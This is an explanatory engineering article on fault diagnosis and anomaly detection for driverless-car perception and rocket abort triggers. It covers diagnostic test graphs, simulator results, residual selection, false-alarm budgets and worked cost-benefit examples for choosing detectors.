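| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever either output is wrong | Up to 5 |
| May pass if both outputs are wrong | Up to 3 |
| May pass even if only one output is wrong | 0 |

These limits cover fewer faulty modules than they appear to. The system has 16 possible faults, three for each of the four lists and one for each module. A module counts as faulty whenever its list is wrong, so a camera module that misses a pedestrian accounts for two faults, and two modules that make the same mistake account for four. An upper limit of 3 therefore covers only one faulty module out of four, and a limit of 5 covers two.

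Antonante and colleagues proved that adding a test never lowers κ. But κ doesn't measure false alarms, and an unreliable test can cause more. They suggest starting with a small set of tests that covers as many faults as possible, then adding tests that raise κ. Engineers also have to consider the risk of each fault and the resources each test needs.

### The smallest explanation and the most likely one

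The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. Let *f*(*i*) be 1 if fault *i* is present and 0 if not. The software minimises

Σ *f*(*i*)

under the condition that every failed test covers at least one fault that is present. Another condition marks a module as faulty if its output is wrong.

If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar about the number of obstacles, one camera error explains both failed tests. Otherwise, the lidar and the radar would both have to be wrong, so the method selects the camera as the faulty component. The method ignores tests that pass because it assumes that any test can pass by mistake. Under that assumption κ is 0, so the guarantee didn't apply to this method in the experiments.

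The probabilistic method also allows for false alarms. If a test has a probability *d* of detecting each wrong output and a probability *a* of raising a false alarm for each correct one, it passes with probability

Π (1 − *d*)^*f*(*i*) × (1 − *a*)^(1 − *f*(*i*)),

where the product runs over the outputs that the test compares. The software learns these probabilities from labelled examples, along with how often each fault occurs. It then searches for the most likely combination of faults given all the results, using a *factor graph*, a network that links each fault to the tests it affects.

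Suppose that *d* is 90 per cent and *a* is 2 per cent, and that the camera misses an obstacle in 10 per cent of checks and the lidar in 2 per cent. If their counting test fails, there is a 62 per cent chance that only the camera is wrong, a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and an 11 per cent chance that only the lidar is wrong. If the camera also missed obstacles in only 2 per cent of checks, the most likely explanation would be a false alarm, at 52 per cent. The software would then report no fault, despite a 48 per cent chance that something is wrong.

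The learned method uses a *graph neural network*, which stores a list of numbers for each fault and each test result. The network repeatedly updates each list using the lists of linked faults and tests. After training on labelled examples, it classifies each fault as present or absent. Antonante and colleagues tried four versions of the network.

### Results from ten staged scenes

The researchers ran version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They staged ten scenes at different times of day and in different weather. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. Another recreates a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. In a third, two turkeys walk into the road.

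The errors in these tests arose when Apollo misinterpreted the scenes. Antonante and colleagues describe no injected sensor faults, such as a cracked lens or a misaligned lidar. The results therefore show how well the method locates perception errors in general, but not how well it locates broken sensors in particular.

The monitor ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator supplied the true obstacles. The researchers collected 1,650 sets of results, about half of them with at least one fault, and kept 165 for testing. They compared their methods with two baselines. One marks both outputs as wrong whenever a test fails. The other marks only the less reliable output, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and the camera.

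The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no decisions about individual faults. It includes the most accurate of the four graph neural networks.

| Method | Faults in outputs | Faulty modules | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% |
| Graph neural network | 96.5% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Less reliable output is wrong | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
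| Both outputs are wrong | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% |

These scores look better than they are because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The published percentages imply that only 146 of the 1,980 decisions about outputs involved a real fault, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have scored 92.6 per cent. The factor graph found 98 of these faults, or 67 per cent, and raised 17 false alarms. It was the best method overall, but the fixed ranking was better at identifying faulty modules.

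The simple baselines were also better at detecting whether anything was wrong. Averaged over outputs and modules, both were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the factor graph. Antonante and colleagues explain that the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer could therefore make any failed test trigger a cautious response, such as slowing down, and use the factor graph to decide which component to distrust.

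Combining two successive sets of results, 0.3 seconds apart, raised the factor graph's accuracy on outputs only slightly, from 96.7 to 96.9 per cent. Its performance varied widely by scene. With two sets of results, it found 89 per cent of the wrong outputs in the scene with the overturned truck but only 34 per cent in a scene with traffic cones. In a scene with a school bus, it found 42 per cent of the wrong outputs and 3 per cent of the faulty modules. No test checks a module directly, so the software has to infer module faults from the outputs.

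Speed was not a problem. The factor graph took 0.8 milliseconds for one set of results and 2.5 for two.

### An alarm that stopped before the crash

In another scene, which Antonante and colleagues had not used for training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed. The factor graph correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was moving at 8.4 metres per second just before impact and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

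The alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the camera and the lidar both missed it. Their lists agreed, so no test failed. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again. If the car had started braking at the first alarm and accelerated once the alarm stopped, it might still have hit the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the software could remember the deer, since an obstacle that leaves one sensor's view has probably not disappeared.

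They repeated the scene ten times in different light and weather. The first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the accuracy scores because the scene was new. But they cover only one kind of obstacle and a car travelling at about 6 metres per second.

### Unreliable tests and shared mistakes

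The tests often missed faults. In the scene with the turkeys, 93 per cent of the failed tests pointed to a real error, but only 38 per cent of the tests that should have failed did. The factor graph still found 79 per cent of the wrong outputs in that scene by combining two successive sets of tests. Several weak tests can therefore find more faults together than separately, as long as they don't all miss the same ones.

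Mistakes are harder to overcome when several sensors share them. Suppose that fog makes both the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects. The explanation that requires the fewest faulty sensors is that the radar has reported an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the car ignores the radar, it discards the only correct measurement. Slowing down for any obstacle that even one sensor reports would be safer, but would cause more false braking.

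Nine of the 18 tests compare a sensor's list with the fused list, which the software calculates from the sensors. If the camera reports an obstacle that isn't there and the fusion module accepts it, the two lists agree. These tests can reveal mistakes in the fusion, but they provide weaker evidence about a sensor than comparing it with an independent sensor.

The monitor also can't determine why a module is wrong. If a pedestrian is missing from the camera list, the cause could be mud on the lens or a neural network that missed the pedestrian in a clear image. A test for a blocked lens could separate the two causes.

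### From the simulator to the road

The researchers split the samples at random, so a test sample could come from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample. At 8 metres per second, the car moves only 2.4 metres in that time, and the obstacles hardly change. The overlap probably makes the learned methods look better than they would in an unfamiliar scene.

It also weakens a statistical guarantee that Antonante and colleagues provide. With *N* possible faults and *n* independent samples, the expected number of mistakes per sample exceeds the observed average by at most

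*N* √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 16 faults, 165 samples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 1.7 mistakes. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per sample in the test, so the bound would be 2.8. But samples from the same drive are not independent, and the bound applies only to future drives with the same mix of scenes.

Faults would be much rarer on a real road than in the staged scenes, so a monitor that learned its probabilities from those scenes would report faults too often. The simulated images may also have caused some of the errors, because Apollo's camera network was trained on real images. A real car has no simulator to supply the true positions of obstacles, so engineers would have to label recordings another way. Antonante and colleagues suggest software that processes a recording after the drive and uses later images to correct earlier ones.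 They had not yet tested the monitor on real driving data.

More recent research includes the physical sensor faults missing from earlier work. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) models damaged or blocked cameras and misaligned lidars, then injects these faults into a driving system to see which ones make it unsafe. The paper tests the driving system rather than a monitor, but engineers could use the same faults to check whether a monitor identifies the faulty sensor. They could add radar faults with the toolkit from Possenti and colleagues.

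*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a different method for diagnosing faults that look alike. The method predicts what the perception software should output under each possible fault, and uses the vehicle's control inputs to make the faults easier to detect and tell apart.

For example, suppose the camera and lidar disagree by 1 degree about the direction of a parked van straight ahead. A single comparison can't show which sensor has slipped on its mount. If the car drives straight towards the van, the slipped sensor's sideways error shrinks from about 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres to 0.2 metres at 10 metres. The van therefore seems to slide sideways by 0.7 metres in that sensor's data but stays in place in the other's. The car has to drive 40 metres to collect this evidence, so the method is better suited to finding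 a slipped mount than to detecting that the camera has just missed a pedestrian.

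## Choosing which anomaly types to detect

Adding more detectors to a car like the one in the simulator would eventually do more harm than good. Most of them would catch some anomalies, but each one also needs data to test it, uses computing time and raises false alarms.

Engineers can build a targeted detector for every anomaly type they can list, build targeted detectors for only the most harmful types, or rely on one general detector.

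| | Every listed type | A few targeted detectors | One general detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything on the list and little else | The most harmful listed types | Part of everything, including unlisted types |
| False alarms | Add up over many detectors | Add up over a few detectors | One rate, usually high |
| Delay | Can suit each type | Can suit each type | One compromise between sudden and slow anomalies |
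| Computing cost | Grows with the list unless detectors share a network | Low to moderate | One network, often a large one |
| Test data | Examples of every type | Examples of a few types | Normal data for training, and many kinds of anomaly for testing |
| Upkeep | Many detectors to retest after a change | A few detectors to retest, and a list to revise | New normal data whenever the sensors or surroundings change |
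| Safe fallback | The alarm usually identifies one | The alarm usually identifies one | The fallback has to suit any cause |

Detecting every anomaly type soon becomes impractical. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines for imitating sensor faults. If a car had a separate detector for each, and each wrongly stopped the car once in 1,000 hours, the car would make a false stop about every 11 hours. Engineers would also need to test each detector on 59 independent examples without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of its faults. The whole catalogue would require more than 5,500 examples. Real examples are hard to get because faults are rare, collecting data on them is slow and expensive, and some don't appear until a system has run for years, as Jung, Ng and colleagues point out in *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven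 anomaly classifiers for fault isolation*.

Many anomaly types can share a detector. Mud, snow and condensation on a camera window all call for cleaning the window or ignoring the camera, so one blockage detector can cover them. Splitting a type makes sense only if its subtypes look different in the data or need different fallbacks.

How specific an alarm must be about its cause depends on the available fallbacks. A backup sensor can replace a failed camera, but it doesn't help when the system misunderstands the scene, as with the truck carrying traffic lights. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) advises against any fallback that relies on getting a better answer when an object belongs to no class the network was trained to recognize. A general alarm doesn't distinguish these cases, so the car needs a response that is safe in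 all of them, such as slowing down.

A crewed rocket is a better setting for an alarm that doesn't identify the cause of a failure. NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) has *abort triggers*, detectors that signal the crew capsule to escape from a failing rocket. Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson explain in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection* that neither the location nor the cause of the failure matters during the escape. The capsule has to leave in any case, and investigators can look for the cause later.

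Running detectors in sequence can save computing time, because once one rejects an input, the later ones don't have to run. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* does this with three monitors for an aircraft that finds the runway by camera. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach it was designed for, the second checks the picture's overall appearance, and the third examines values inside the runway detector. The sequence saves little in normal operation, because a normal picture goes through all three. The monitors also can't replace one another. When the researchers added fog, blur and noise to 2,212 test pictures, they left the recorded positions unchanged, so the position monitor couldn't detect the damage.

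### From a list of hazards to the value of a detector

A hazard analysis starts with what must not happen and works back to something a detector can measure. Ferreira and colleagues use the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers can turn this requirement into a check that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Writing such a check is harder for software that interprets camera images, and a rule based on raw sensor data may be too cautious to use.

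For each failure on the list, engineers estimate how often it happens, how much harm it does, what already protects the system and how much warning a detector could give. Suppose cars' cameras become blocked 2,000 times in a million hours of driving. If the lens washer or another sensor deals with 90 per cent of these cases, 200 remain. If one in five of those leads to a collision, blockage causes 40 collisions. An engineer who forgot the existing protection would estimate 400 and overstate the value of a new detector tenfold.

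Warning time limits what even an accurate detector can achieve. If it recognises 98 per cent of blockages and 97 per cent of its alarms come early enough for the car to respond, it prevents about 95 per cent of the harm. If only half came early enough, it would prevent 49 per cent. *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis* distinguishes rocket failures by how much time they leave the crew to escape. Some leave plenty, some leave too little, and in a large share the crew can survive only if detection and escape are fast enough. A faster detector helps most with this last group.

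#### How NASA valued its abort triggers

Lo and colleagues consider it technically and financially infeasible to monitor every way the SLS could fail, so they estimated what each proposed trigger would contribute. For each way the mission could be lost, they took the combinations of failures that could cause it, with probabilities from NASA's risk model, and identified the triggers that could detect them. They then estimated how much of the risk each trigger covered and its minimum, most likely and maximum warning times. Finally, they looked up the chance that the capsule would escape.

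A trigger can also cause a needless abort, which ends the mission and puts the crew through an escape that might fail. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 100,000 flights suffer a certain failure. If a trigger detects 90 per cent of them and the escape works 80 per cent of the time, it saves 144 crews. If it also raises a false alarm on ten other flights, it loses those ten missions and, on average, two crews. NASA must weigh a net 142 crews saved against ten lost missions, each of which Lo and colleagues think could cost up to a billion dollars.

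Overlapping triggers should not each get full credit, because the capsule needs only one alarm. If two independent triggers each detect 90 per cent of cases of a failure, the first catches 90 cases in 100 and the second adds only nine. A trigger should also get no credit for detecting failures that the rocket can survive. If one of the three flight computers fails, the other two carry on, so an abort would end a flight that could have succeeded.

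The threshold affects warning time as well as false alarms. A failing tank's pressure usually keeps moving away from normal, so a threshold further from normal may delay the alarm without preventing it. If the pressure falls by 2 per cent of its normal value each second, moving the threshold from 10 to 20 per cent below normal delays the alarm by five seconds. Having fewer false alarms is worth that delay if the crew still has time to escape. When normal and failed values overlap heavily, Lo and colleagues suggest monitoring a different quantity, or an additional one.

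This kind of analysis takes a lot of work. NASA started defining the failure scenarios in 2005 for an earlier rocket, and multiple departments revised them over several years. Lo and colleagues believe theirs may be the first such assessment of a complete set of detectors and responses for a large, complex system.

For learned perception, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the same things as safety gain (the danger a monitor removes), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation the monitor prevents). Simulators make all three easier to measure. An earlier version of the Ferreira survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), describes work in which researchers ran the same scenes with and without a monitor and counted the accidents it avoided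 and its unnecessary interventions.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a driverless car. One unit of harm equals one serious collision, and all figures are per million hours of driving. With existing protection in place, sensor anomalies cause 100 units of harm, including 5 from types that nobody has foreseen.

A detector that targets one anomaly type removes 95 per cent of the harm from that type, but it also causes 1,000 false stops. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so each false stop adds 0.005 units of harm, for a total of 5 units.

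| Anomaly type | Harm | Harm removed | Cost of false stops | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blockage | 40 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| Glare | 30 | 28.5 | 5 | 23.5 |
| Lidar dropout | 15 | 14.25 | 5 | 9.25 |
| Calibration drift | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| All four | 95 | 90.25 | 20 | 70.25 |

All four detectors are worth adding. Now suppose engineers discover that a single fault causes all the unforeseen harm. A fifth detector for that fault would remove 4.75 units of harm but cost 5, a net loss of 0.25. With these numbers, an anomaly type has to cause at least 5/0.95 ≈ 5.3 units of harm to justify its own detector.

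A general detector removes 60 per cent of the harm from any cause but makes 10,000 false stops, or one every 100 hours. Used alone, it removes 60 units of harm but its false stops add 50, for a net reduction of 10. The blockage detector alone achieves a net reduction more than three times as large.

Adding the general detector to the four targeted ones makes the car less safe. The targeted detectors leave 4.75 units of the harm they were built for, plus the 5 unforeseen units. The general detector removes 60 per cent of these 9.75 units and costs 50:

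0.6 × 9.75 − 50 ≈ −44.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the general detector catches 60 per cent of what the targeted detectors miss. A smear too faint for the blockage detector may well be too faint for the general detector too.

The order in which engineers consider the detectors can also mislead them. If the car already has the general detector, drift causes only 4 units of harm, and adding a drift detector would give a net loss of 1.2. An engineer who never reconsidered the general detector would keep it and add the other three, for a net gain of 27.3 instead of 70.25. Comparing every possible set of detectors is safer, and five candidates give only 32 sets.

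#### When the general detector pays

Suppose that the unforeseen harm is 40 units instead of 5. The four targeted detectors then leave 44.75 units, of which the general detector removes 26.85. At 10,000 false stops it still loses about 23. It pays only if it makes fewer than

26.85/0.005 = 5,370

false stops, or one in about 186 hours. With the original 5 units of unforeseen harm, the limit is 1,170, or one in about 855 hours. For comparison, the street-scene detectors that rejected 5 per cent of normal pictures would reject 1,800 an hour if they judged each picture alone.

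The result also changes if the general alarm only slows the car. If each false slowdown does 0.0005 units of harm, 10,000 of them do 5 units. Adding the detector to the other four then gives a net benefit of 0.85 units, even with only 5 units of unforeseen harm. But slowing prevents fewer collisions than stopping. If it removes 30 per cent of the remaining harm instead of 60, the benefit before subtracting false slowdowns falls to 2.9 units, which is less than the 5 units of harm they do.

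### Choosing sensors and residuals

Once engineers know which faults matter, they have to choose what to measure. *Sensor Placement for Fault Diagnosis* (Krysander and Frisk, 2008) presents a method for finding the smallest sets of sensors that let software detect given faults and tell them apart.

In their example, five quantities, *x*₁ to *x*₅, influence one another, and four faults can disturb them. Two of the equations are

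*ẋ*₄ = −4*x*₄ + *x*₅ + *f*₃ and *ẋ*₅ = −5*x*₅ + *u* + *f*₄,

where a dot means a rate of change, *u* is a known control signal, and *f*₃ and *f*₄ are zero unless a fault occurs. If a sensor measures *y* = *x*₄, the software can eliminate *x*₅ and calculate the residual

*r* = 20*y* + 9*ẏ* + *ÿ* − *u* = 5*f*₃ + *ḟ*₃ + *f*₄.

Without faults, *r* is zero. Either fault can change it, so the sensor makes both detectable, but this one residual can't show which has occurred.

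A single sensor on *x*₁ would reveal all four faults, because every disturbance eventually reaches *x*₁. Telling the faults apart takes two sensors, such as one on *x*₁ and one on *x*₃, although two of the faults remain indistinguishable because they enter the same equation in the same way. The added sensors can also fail, and isolating their faults takes three sensors, for example two on *x*₁ and one on *x*₃.

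To use the method, engineers need to know only which quantities appear in which equations, so they can apply it before they have an accurate model. Because the method uses only this information, it gives only best-case results, and noise may hide a fault that the equations make detectable.

#### Ranking the candidates

A model can yield thousands of candidate residuals, according to Eriksson and Sundström, in *Sequential Residual Generator Selection for Fault Detection*. They rank the candidates by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how different a residual's values are with and without a fault:

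*K* = average of ln(*p*(*r*)/*q*(*r*)) during the fault,

where *p* is the density of the residual's values with the fault and *q* the density without it. If the noise is normal and the fault only shifts the average by Γ standard deviations, *K* = Γ²/2. Engineers can calculate this before choosing any threshold.

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and one of them reads 1 unit too high. Comparing it with one other sensor gives Γ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and *K* = 0.25. Comparing it with the average of the other two gives Γ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 and *K* ≈ 0.33, so this comparison needs about a quarter fewer readings to collect the same evidence. In a simulation of two water tanks, Eriksson and Sundström found that one of eight residuals built from the same equations detected a sensor fault clearly better than the other seven.

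A large set of residuals often contains many that add little. In *Residual Selection for Consistency Based Diagnosis Using Machine Learning Models*, Frisk and Krysander (2018) used data from a car engine with seven kinds of fault to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. They used it to rank 42 residuals, and the best 12 diagnosed the faults almost as well as all 42. A Fault Diagnosis Toolbox tutorial on the method, *Random Forest Test Selection*, calculates how false alarms, missed detections and isolation change as residuals are added, so engineers can see where to stop. It also shows that one of the seven faults can't be isolated even with all 42 residuals and a perfect model.

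*Residual Selection for Fault Detection and Isolation Using Convex Optimization* (Jung and Frisk, 2018) searches for the smallest set of residuals that still guarantees a required performance, using both the model's structure and data from real faults. *A Combined Data-Driven and Model-Based Residual Selection Algorithm* (Jung and Sundstrom, 2017) also uses model structure and data, because a residual that looks ideal in theory may perform badly with real data. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) addresses having too few residuals. It generates 441 candidates from an engine's seven original residuals and adds the best 14, which made the faults easier to tell apart in simulation.

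These methods all choose tests based on a list of known faults. A residual that adds nothing for seven known faults may be the only one that would respond to an eighth. Cutting 42 residuals to 12 could therefore reduce coverage of unlisted faults, and tests on the listed faults would not show the loss. Before discarding a residual, engineers should check whether the others still cover the same parts of the machine.

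### A combined false-alarm budget

Discarding tests does reduce false alarms. If each of *m* independent tests has a false-alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

With α at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a normal input is 34 per cent for 42 independent tests and 11 per cent for 12. False alarms also accumulate inside a single monitor that runs several checks. The appearance monitor for runway pictures checks brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects a picture if any of them is extreme. If each check independently rejects 1 per cent of normal pictures, the monitor rejects 3.9 per cent of them.

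Engineers can instead limit the chance of a false alarm for the whole system and divide that limit, α, among the tests. The *Bonferroni correction* gives each of *m* tests a false-alarm rate of α/*m*, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below α even if the tests are related, but makes each test less sensitive. If a fault shifts a residual by three standard deviations, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent detects it in 75 per cent of readings. If 12 tests share that 1 per cent, each detects it in only 44 per cent.

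Dividing false stops equally among the detectors is rarely best. In the worked example, suppose that allowing 200 more false stops would raise either the blockage detector's or the drift detector's detection rate by 5 percentage points. The extra stops would do 1 unit of harm in either case, but the higher detection rate would prevent 2 units of harm from blockage and only 0.5 from drift, so the extra stops should go to the blockage detector.

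The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the average share of alarms that are false. The software sorts the p-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* where the p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and raises an alarm for that test and all those before it. With α at 5 per cent and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.3 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three tests raise alarms. The Bonferroni correction would raise only one. However, a car usually has no fault, and any alarm is then false. The procedure may still raise alarms in up to 5 per cent of these fault-free checks, so it is better suited to deciding which tests to trust after a confirmed fault than to deciding when to stop a car.

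#### Confirmation and screening

An SLS abort trigger needs two measurements to agree, which Lo and colleagues call detection and confirmation. If each measurement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance that both do is one in a million. Shared causes of error make this more likely, as they do with an airliner's vanes. Confirmation also increases missed detections. If each measurement independently detects 95 per cent of failures, both detect the same failure only about 90 per cent of the time.

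NASA also screens sensor data before a trigger uses them. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues developed a way to calculate limits on a trigger's false alarms and missed detections that accounts for this screening. The calculation has to include screening because screening can also fail, as when ispace's lander discarded a correct altitude.

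False alarms can also lead a system to identify the wrong component as faulty. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) describes consistency-based diagnosis as highly sensitive to them. This method rules out every explanation that can't account for a failed test, so one false alarm can rule out the true fault. To address this, the study combines several learned models and estimates how uncertain their predictions are, because a large residual is weaker evidence of a fault when the prediction is doubtful.

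### The harm from types nobody listed

The figure of 5 units for unforeseen harm is the least reliable number in the worked example. Jung and colleagues describe the known faults as only a subset of the faults that can occur, and nobody can count the rest. Tests and incident records still give some idea of how large the unforeseen harm is.

If a test fleet drives for *T* hours without a harmful anomaly of an unlisted type, the true rate of such anomalies could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100,000 hours, this upper limit is about 30 per million hours. If each anomaly causes one unit of harm, the unforeseen harm could be 5 units per million hours or nearly 30. Ruling out more than 5 would take about 600,000 hours without such an anomaly.

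Another estimate, known as *Good-Turing*, uses incident records to approximate the probability that the next incident will be of a new type. It equals the share of recorded incidents whose type has occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 12 types appear only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure harm, and one unfamiliar fault in shared software could do more damage than hundreds of dirty lenses. It also depends on how finely people sort the incidents, leaves out anomalies that nobody noticed, and assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, which may not hold after a change of sensor or destination.

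The benefit of a general detector is just as uncertain, because no test can include anomaly types that nobody has thought of, and no detector can beat chance on every possible anomaly. The table gives the highest number of false stops at which the general detector would still be worth adding to the four targeted ones, assuming it removes 60 per cent of the harm left over from listed types.

| Unforeseen harm | Limit if it removes 60% of unforeseen harm | Limit if it removes 20% |
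|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,170 | 770 |
| 40 | 5,370 | 2,170 |
| 80 | 10,170 | 3,770 |

The general detector in the example, with 10,000 false stops, is worth adding only in the most favourable case, where unforeseen types cause 80 units of harm and the detector removes 60 per cent of that harm. A team that doesn't know whether the harm is 5 or 40 units can still conclude that this detector shouldn't stop the car. If the detector made 3,000 false stops, the decision would depend on how much harm unforeseen types cause and how much of it the detector removes, which are the two numbers the team knows least about.

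### How broad the coverage should be

The best argument for broad coverage is that a list of anomaly types is limited to what engineers knew when they wrote it. Hodge and colleagues observe that traditional safety assurance requires most of the safety knowledge in advance, while more autonomous systems tend to work in less predictable surroundings. A driverless car also has nobody on board to notice a strange noise or a picture that looks wrong. Even a broad detector that catches only a fifth of unforeseen anomalies catches some that the best targeted detectors miss.

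The argument for narrow coverage is that a false alarm always does some harm, while the benefit of a general detector can only be guessed. Engineers can test a targeted detector against the fault it was built for and pair it with a suitable fallback. A simple rule, such as a limit on the aircraft's position during an approach, is also easier to verify and certify than a learned score. Ferreira and colleagues expect deliberate attacks to fool generic monitors, which is another reason to use targeted detectors.

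With these figures, the argument for narrow detection is stronger as long as a general alarm stops the car. It is much weaker if the alarm only saves a recording for engineers to examine, because a false alarm then uses only some storage and a few minutes of an engineer's time. At ten minutes per review, 10,000 false alarms per million hours of driving take about 1,700 hours to review. The recordings can't prevent the first collision caused by a new anomaly type, but they can reveal the type before it causes many more. They also provide the examples needed to build and test a targeted detector, which is worth building if the type causes more than about 5.3 units of harm.
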